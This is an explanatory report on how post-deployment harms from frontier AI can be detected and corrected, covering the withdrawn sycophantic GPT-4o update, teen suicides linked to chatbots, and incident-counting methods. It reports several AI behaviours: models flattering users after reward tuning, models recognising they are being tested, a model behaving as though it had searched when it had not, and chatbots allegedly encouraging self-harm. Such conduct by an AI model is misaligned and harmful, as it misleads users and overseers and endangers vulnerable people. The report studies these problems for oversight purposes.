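# Which harms from frontier AI models can be observed and corrected after deployment

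## Four properties that decide whether a harm can be found and fixed after release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Some harms come to light only after a developer has tested a model and released it to the public or to businesses that build products on it. The developer can then change, restrict or withdraw the model, but how well this works depends on the harm. If a chatbot starts insulting people, users will complain the same afternoon, and the developer can restore the previous version. But a chatbot may give slightly wrong advice about medicines for a year before anyone compares cases.

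Premarket assurance is evidence that a model is acceptably safe, required before release much as trials are required before a drug is sold. Post-deployment evidence is what people learn about the model's safety from real use, from sources such as logs, complaints, incident reports, field studies and court records. Premarket assurance can prevent a harm outright, but it takes time and relies on guesses about how people will use the model. Post-deployment evidence doesn't need those guesses, but often someone has already suffered the harm by the time it is available.

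### Why testing before release misses some harms

Developers test a model mostly by sending it prompts and grading the answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, identifies three weaknesses in this method. The test suite may be too narrow to include the use that triggers a fault. Testers choose many prompts for their difficulty, so the failure rate on the test does not predict the failure rate in ordinary use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from standard evaluations as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may not behave differently, but if it does, the test results do not show how it will behave after release.

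Some harms cannot appear in a test. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists interactions with other software and organisations that exist only outside the laboratory, harms that take time to develop, and models that gain abilities after release when somebody connects them to new tools. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) adds businesses that unintentionally weaken a model's safety features by fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes).

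Scale also matters. Evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while models in service process billions a day. If testers run n independent conversations, each with the same chance p of a harmful answer, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths and no complications.

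A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no harm has therefore shown only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), that could still mean up to 30,000 harms a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean conversations, and could still mean up to 100 harms a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who treat the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later decisions can make bad ones. They would combine the clean result with whatever else is known about the risk. The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which Williams and colleagues doubt.

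Better methods narrow the gap but don't close it. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolate from the worst prompts. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But their method extrapolates across up to three orders of magnitude, and going from thousands of queries to billions would require extrapolating across six.

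Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after release, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time. But it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Even an audit of real traffic can miss rare misbehaviour. The group found no new type of misbehaviour in about 700,000 sampled conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a type only once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new types. Under those assumptions, they could rule out new misbehaviour only above roughly 0.003 per cent, or about 3,000 cases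 a day on the invented service.

### The four properties

Whether evidence from use can make up for what testing misses depends on four properties of the harm.

Detection latency is the time between when a harm first occurs and when someone able to act on it recognises it. It may be hours for an abusive chatbot and many months for users' growing dependence on one. Visibility is whether anyone willing and able to report the harm can see it. A customer can see an overcharge on her bill, but a reader who believes a false answer does not know there is anything to report. Attributability is whether investigators can trace the harm to a particular model, version and developer, which is easy with a saved chat log and hard with an audio clip that strangers have forwarded. Reversibility is how much of the harm people can stop or undo once they recognise it, and it ranges from an overcharge, which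 can be refunded, to a death, which is permanent.

The four properties vary independently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two types of event in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video of real people, have been reported with a median delay of one day since 2021. Yet nobody can recall the software used to make them, because users had copied it thousands of times before any authority took an interest. Incidents with self-driving cars took 170 days on average to be reported, but the cars are easier to withdraw because a few companies run the fleets under government permits. Uber, for example, suspended all its autonomous driving immediately after a fatal crash in 2018. The two delays are not directly comparable, since a few very late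 reports can raise a mean far more than a median, but this does not affect the difference in what anyone could do afterwards.

Harms can also be visible without being attributable, or the reverse. Millions of people may watch a fake video when nobody can identify who made it or what software they used. A harmful private conversation can be recorded in a developer's logs with the model version attached, yet go unnoticed because the user never complains and no one reads it. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya accept that it may be impossible to tie broad effects, such as those on employment, to a specific model, and suggest that researchers track general indicators.

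### From the first harm to the correction

A harm that gets corrected goes through six stages: it occurs, someone notices it, someone reports it, someone connects the separate reports, investigators find the cause, and a correction takes effect. Detection latency usually ends at the fourth stage, when someone who can act sees a pattern, but people continue to be harmed until the sixth. Each stage can stall for a different reason. When ten complaints go to ten different businesses, each looks like an isolated oddity. A developer who has seen the pattern may still not know whether the cause is the new model weights, the standing instructions or a faulty search tool.

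Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured some of these stages at Microsoft, using incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Staff and customers, rather than automatic monitors, caught 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 time units, against 0.65 in other cloud services (the real unit is undisclosed). Immaturity explains part of the difference, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Most of the AI incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent of the serious ones involved invalid output, and users often reported those. Outages are among the easiest faults for a machine to detect, so automatic monitors probably catch an even smaller share of subtle harms.

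Legal reporting deadlines affect only the third stage, so they don't help with a harm that nobody has noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines in two such laws. The EU's AI Act allows 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. The laws also differ in which incidents they cover. The EU's definition mainly covers harm that has happened, which leaves out most near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk, even when no one is hurt.

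### Who can see what

A user sees only their own conversation. They notice a rude answer at once, but a false one only if they already know the truth, and the most damaging conversations may be ones they would not show anyone. A bystander, such as a worried parent or the person whose face appears in a fake video, sees the result but not the conversation that led to it. A business that builds a product on the model gets complaints from its own customers, but not complaints about the same problem sent to other businesses.

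The developer is best placed to connect cases because it can search many conversations. But it doesn't learn what users do after they close the window, and it may not be able to study every conversation. Williams and colleagues worked inside OpenAI but still left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, requests that came through other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, may have no logs.

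Regulators depend on others for information about harms. Private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A legal duty to report can give regulators more of this information. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the press-based database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than 4 incidents, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. The lack of entries in a public database for a given month is therefore poor evidence that no harm occurred.

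Sidhu and colleagues note that detecting harms with diffuse effects may depend entirely on the people affected coming forward. When a harm is too diffuse, private or personal for people to report, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends surveys and data from the companies instead. Online posts are another source. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million summaries of Reddit posts from an 18-month period and collected 575,000 posts about harms from AI, including distinct kinds of privacy violation that were missing from expert lists. This method still depends on people knowing that something has gone wrong and choosing to write about it, and a post seldom establishes which model version was involved.

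### How harm accrues before a correction

The cost of delay follows from a simple product:

harm accrued before correction = N × p × s × L

N is the number of exposures per day, where an exposure is an occasion when the harm could occur, such as one conversation. The chance of harm per exposure is p, the severity of each harm is s, and L is the number of days from the first harm until a correction takes effect. L covers all six stages, so it is longer than detection latency. Suppose one conversation in a million does harm on the invented service, which has 100 million conversations a day, and s is 1, so the product counts cases. The resulting 100 harms a day add up to 400 if the developer corrects the fault in 4 days, or 20,000 if it takes 200 days.

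Testing before release mainly reduces p, and monitoring reduces L. Cutting the delay from 200 days to 4 spares as many people as making each conversation fifty times safer. The case for relying on correction rests on this arithmetic, which is sound for harms that are individually small and keep recurring, but not for harms where a single event is intolerable. Suppose that one conversation in 100 billion helped to cause a mass killing. The service would produce about one such event every 1,000 days, and even an instant correction afterwards could prevent only later events.

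The formula treats N and p as constant, but use may grow during the delay, and misuse may spread as people copy each other. Estimating p requires counting exposures as well as harms. In the self-driving data, monthly incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles. The rate per million miles therefore appeared to fall, though the trend was too noisy to be statistically significant. Poor visibility distorts the estimate more, because unreported harms make p look small and give nobody a reason to shorten L.

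### Stopping further harm and undoing past harm

Reversibility has two parts. A developer may be able to stop a harm from spreading to new people and still have no means of restoring those whom it has already reached. The available corrections differ in this respect and in how much the developer must know before using them:

- A patch changes the model or what surrounds it, for instance by further training or by a filter on its output. The developer needs some idea of the cause.
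- A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. It can come before a full diagnosis, which is why engineers under time pressure favour it: at Microsoft, Chen and colleagues traced 21.5 per cent of the serious AI incidents to code bugs, but code changes made up only 7.6 per cent of the fixes. It fails if the earlier version has the same fault.
- Restricted access keeps the model running for some people or purposes. O'Brien and colleagues list blocks on individual users, caps on requests per hour, limits on the tools that a model can operate, and bans on high-stakes uses.
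- Withdrawal takes the model off the market. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. US regulators of drugs, consumer protection and road safety also have recall and enforcement powers that can reach products with AI in them, as Gailmard and colleagues point out.
- Compensation pays the people who were hurt. It stops nothing by itself, and a claimant normally has to show whose model did the damage, so it depends on attributability.

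Only compensation addresses harm already done, and money is a partial remedy for a leaked secret or an injury. Harms from open-weight models are harder to correct, since O'Brien and colleagues consider access restrictions on these models largely unenforceable. Someone other than the developer may still control a channel through which the harm must pass. Abraham and colleagues found that their risk signal for deepfakes fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but they found no such effect from later frameworks such as the EU AI Act. That signal comes from reported incidents, so it may partly reflect what the press chose to cover.

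Corrections can themselves cause harm. The harms that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit included grief at the discontinuation of an AI companion. Tay and Galactica were easy to remove because few products relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate longer when many products rely on a model, since a sudden shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance. In one of their scenarios, the developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy.

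## The over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or planning something harmful. At first, researchers mostly measured it as agreement with false statements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader kind that they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, a model might tell a user who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her. This reply flatters her even though it contradicts her, and a fact-check would not catch it.

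In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so blatantly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This was close to a best case for correcting a harm after release, but OpenAI removed only the worst of the flattery.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Over the weekend, users posted many examples of the chatbot's flattery on social media. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". VentureBeat reported that the early critics included Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for three days in 2023, and Clement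 Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users should follow later that day. About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback.

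### What had changed in training

OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

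OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changing them can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the frank answer's total score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the frank answer until w reaches one third and the flattering answer once w exceeds it, so a modest shift in weights can reverse what the model learns.

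### What the tests showed, and why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, OpenAI staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch, raised doubts, with some saying that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive signals from users, which it later described as the wrong call.

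Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. One, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users and prolonged conversations too readily. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI maintains in its post that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the employees' account. In both accounts, however, testers objected and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

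An A/B test already provides a small amount of post-deployment evidence. OpenAI's was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for giving answers people liked. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. A direct test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and OpenAI could have built one without releasing the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on its own when it released the update.

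### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, hallucination, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had also said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and would let users choose among several default personalities.

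The commercial pressure behind the original decision did not go away after these promises. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

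### Why users caught it within a weekend

The change was abrupt, so regular users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with the one they had used on Wednesday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of them encountered the same fault at the same time. The fault was also easy to show in a screenshot. When the chatbot said that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, the user could post the answer, and readers needed no expertise to see that the idea was poor. Public posts also let people see that separate cases were part of the same problem. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could undo the update before it had finished working out the cause.

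The public hated a version that the A/B testers had liked, and the reason remains unclear. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that users prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side but find them unbearable when every answer flatters. Her guess doesn't explain why HH's test users also came back more often. Alternatively, the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while many other users were content.

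Flattery may also be easiest to notice when it comes with compliments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 224-person experiment, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its position towards the user's. Participants found a complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it shifted its position, but they trusted a neutral-sounding one more when it did the same. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar bias in ChatGPT users' complaints. Many called sycophancy irritating rather than harmful, and only about 0.26 per cent of users raised the concern that it could distort people's view of themselves.

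### The milder version that came back

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Altman had said as much that weekend, when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. No public outcry forced OpenAI to withdraw GG, although Altman and other leaders had been receiving odd emails since March from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were an early sign of the delusions that some users developed.

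If ChatGPT remained mildly sycophantic from late March until GPT-5 arrived in August, it did so for at least four months, or roughly 120 days. HH, the withdrawn April update, was in use for five days. GG, the milder version, would therefore have done as much total harm as HH if it did about one twenty-fourth as much harm per day. Nobody has measured the daily harm of either version, but the difference in duration is a reason to worry more about GG, which nobody rushed to remove.

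Models from other companies were also mildly sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by construction. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Few users would think to report such a polite and plausible answer.

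The same team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone the forum had blamed in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received sycophantic answers and those who received critical ones.

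| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the experiments that varied tone and used live chat, they trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. A developer who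 tracked only ratings and return visits would conclude that the more harmful model was better.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these experiments. The comparison model disapproved of the user, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. They did not include a neutral model, partly because participants often read neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, and its results are more modest. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, or less likely to consider that person's perspective, than a conversation with a neutral model did. The study measured different outcomes from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so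 it is not a failed replication, but it suggests that flattery alone has less effect than the table implies.

Longer use did have an effect. The same researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, and they had chosen conversation topics where uncritical approval could be harmful. Users are unlikely to complain about such a small change, but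 it could still matter across hundreds of millions of people.

Two of the obvious remedies also look weak. One is to let users choose, as OpenAI planned with its default personalities. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The other is to warn people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot under different banners. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The margins of error still allow for a small benefit, a drop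 in certainty of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

These experiments on users' judgement all used models of the GPT-4o generation or replies written to be sycophantic, so they are better evidence of how flattery affects people than of how much 2026 models flatter. Developers can look for sycophancy in their own logs. Anthropic analysed tens of thousands of real conversations and found sycophancy most often in relationship advice (cited by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues).

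### What the rollback could not undo

HH scores well on the first three of the four properties. Detection latency was about three days because anyone who used the product could see the fault. It was also easy to attribute, since the complaints began just after a dated release from a single company, although OpenAI could say only that several training changes had probably combined to cause it. GG scores worse on all three. Altman publicly admitted the problem about a month after GG's release, users had little reason to complain about answers they liked, and someone who falls out with a friend after months of agreeable advice cannot show that the advice was responsible. Researchers can detect such effects by randomly assigning people to different models and comparing averages, but this doesn't identify which individuals were harmed.

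OpenAI could restore an older model, but this would not reverse any decision a user had already made on the update's advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Some users had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and received reassurance, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make serious life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions contacting people who had received such advice, and the company admitted that its release notes had said too little about the update, so some users may never have learned that the praise came from a faulty version.

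Researchers don't know how long the beliefs themselves last. Cheng and colleagues questioned people right after the conversation, and the final measurements in the three-week study came when the conversations ended. To find out whether people's judgement recovers after a rollback, researchers would have to question them again weeks after the flattery stops.

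## Suicide and self-harm in conversations with chatbots

Users caught the flattering GPT-4o update within a weekend because many of them saw the same fault and posted about it. Some of the most serious harms linked to chatbots took far longer to discover. In two of the best-known cases, American teenagers died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and their parents learned what was in the conversations only after the deaths. Both families allege that the chatbot contributed to their child's death, but no court has decided whether it did.

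### Two deaths and the delays that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died on 28 February 2024 (NewsNation, *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot*). He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that offers role-playing chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, says she learned after his death that he had been talking to several of them and had formed a romantic relationship with one (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*). She sued Character.AI and Google on 22 October 2024 (23 October by some accounts), alleging that the app gave teenagers lifelike companions without proper safeguards.

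Character.AI called the case tragic and said it took users' safety very seriously, while Google told CBS News that it had played no part in developing the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before the court had ruled on the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

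Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents did not know that he was in a suicidal crisis until they found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone after his death, according to The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that GPT-4o made their son dependent on it, urged him to hide his distress from his family, and gave him information and encouragement that helped him to end his life (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

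OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court reply, it said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had also looked for information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI pointed to his "misuse" of the product as a cause of the death, to the extent that anything could be called one. The two accounts of the conversations are partly compatible, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

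The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida sued the company in June and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful.

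The table counts the days from each death.

| Event | Setzer (Character.AI) | Raine (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Family finds the conversations | After the death | After the death |
| Lawsuit | 22 October 2024 (237 days) | 26 August 2025 (137 days) |
| Company announces changes | 29 October 2025: no open-ended chats for under-18s (609 days) | 2 September 2025: plan for the next 120 days (144 days) |
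| Model changes | – | 3 October 2025: updated GPT-5 (175 days); 13 February 2026: GPT-4o leaves the consumer app (308 days) |

Character.AI had made smaller changes around the time of Garcia's suit, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line. OpenAI's September plan included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The plan also included parental controls with blackout hours and restrictions on conversations about suicide. These controls work only on linked family accounts, so a parent has to know about the child's account and connect it.

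OpenAI announced its plan seven days after the Raines sued. Some of the work may have begun earlier, but most of the delay seems to have come before the case was public. GPT-4o, the model named in the suit, stayed in the app for another five months. It was no longer the default, and OpenAI was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models, but users could still choose it.

### Why such a grave harm surfaced late

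The person in crisis was best placed to report a dangerous reply, but may have found it comforting or wanted to keep it secret. Neither boy's parents could see the conversations as they happened. The parents found the conversations later because they had access to their sons' accounts or devices and thought to look. If a family never looks, or cannot unlock the phone, the death will not appear in any count of cases involving chatbots.

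OpenAI, by contrast, had a lot of information. The Raines allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT had stored his age in its memory. If so, the first warning signs came at least three months before his death and about eight months before the lawsuit.

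An automatic flag does not mean that an employee read the message, and the scores could also mislead. According to his family, the last image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk, even though the conversations around it made its meaning clear. A system that scores each message separately could miss the rise in flags over several months, which was the most alarming sign here. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen that rise while Adam was alive.

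### How many users show signs of crisis

Public figures on the scale of the problem come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. OpenAI estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07 per cent show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency
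- 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

There were about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people and 0.07 per cent is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of sensitive conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real traffic for matches. Because matches are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15 per cent) show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them (1,350) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else (about 1,000) will flag about 2,350 people. That would put the rate at 0.24 per cent, and more than four in ten of the people flagged would be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 0.2 per cent, the apparent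 rate would rise to 0.33 per cent, although nothing about the users had changed.

These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post did not give its own. OpenAI did warn that small differences in measurement could change the results significantly and that later figures might not be comparable. False alarms also complicate any plan to alert parents or emergency services, because a detector accurate enough to estimate totals may still be wrong about many of the people it flags.

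The 0.15 per cent figure measures distress among ChatGPT users. It includes those who received a good reply and those who were suicidal before they opened the app, so it does not show how many people the chatbot harmed. Researchers were still relying on the October 2025 figures in 2026, and as of May Google had released no equivalent for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

### Why the number of reported incidents is misleading

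*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the problem that a count of harms means little without a count of exposures. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or use may have doubled. Miles driven serve as the denominator for self-driving cars, but nobody publishes an equivalent for most other uses of AI.

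Santoro advises a project that tries to estimate the missing number. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a paper from that project, Mengesha and colleagues apply their method to chatbots and self-harm. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Here, they ask in how many conversations each year a user in the United States seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them. The event they count is therefore a bad reply, whether or not anyone was hurt afterwards.

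The researchers first looked for matching cases in the AI Incident Database and in a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Because one entry can describe many harms, the model also estimated the number of harms in each. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

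Almost all of that increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide. By publishing a statistic, OpenAI had therefore helped make 2025 look thousands of times worse than 2024. Of the other ten entries, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and one was a warning from the American Psychological Association.

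To estimate exposure, the researchers assumed that OpenAI's 0.15 per cent applied to every chatbot and to both years. They combined it with estimates of weekly American users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI had rated undesirable in its tests. They put this share at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The table compares the results with the database counts.

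| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms estimated from the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| People harmed in the OECD monitor's individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
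| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
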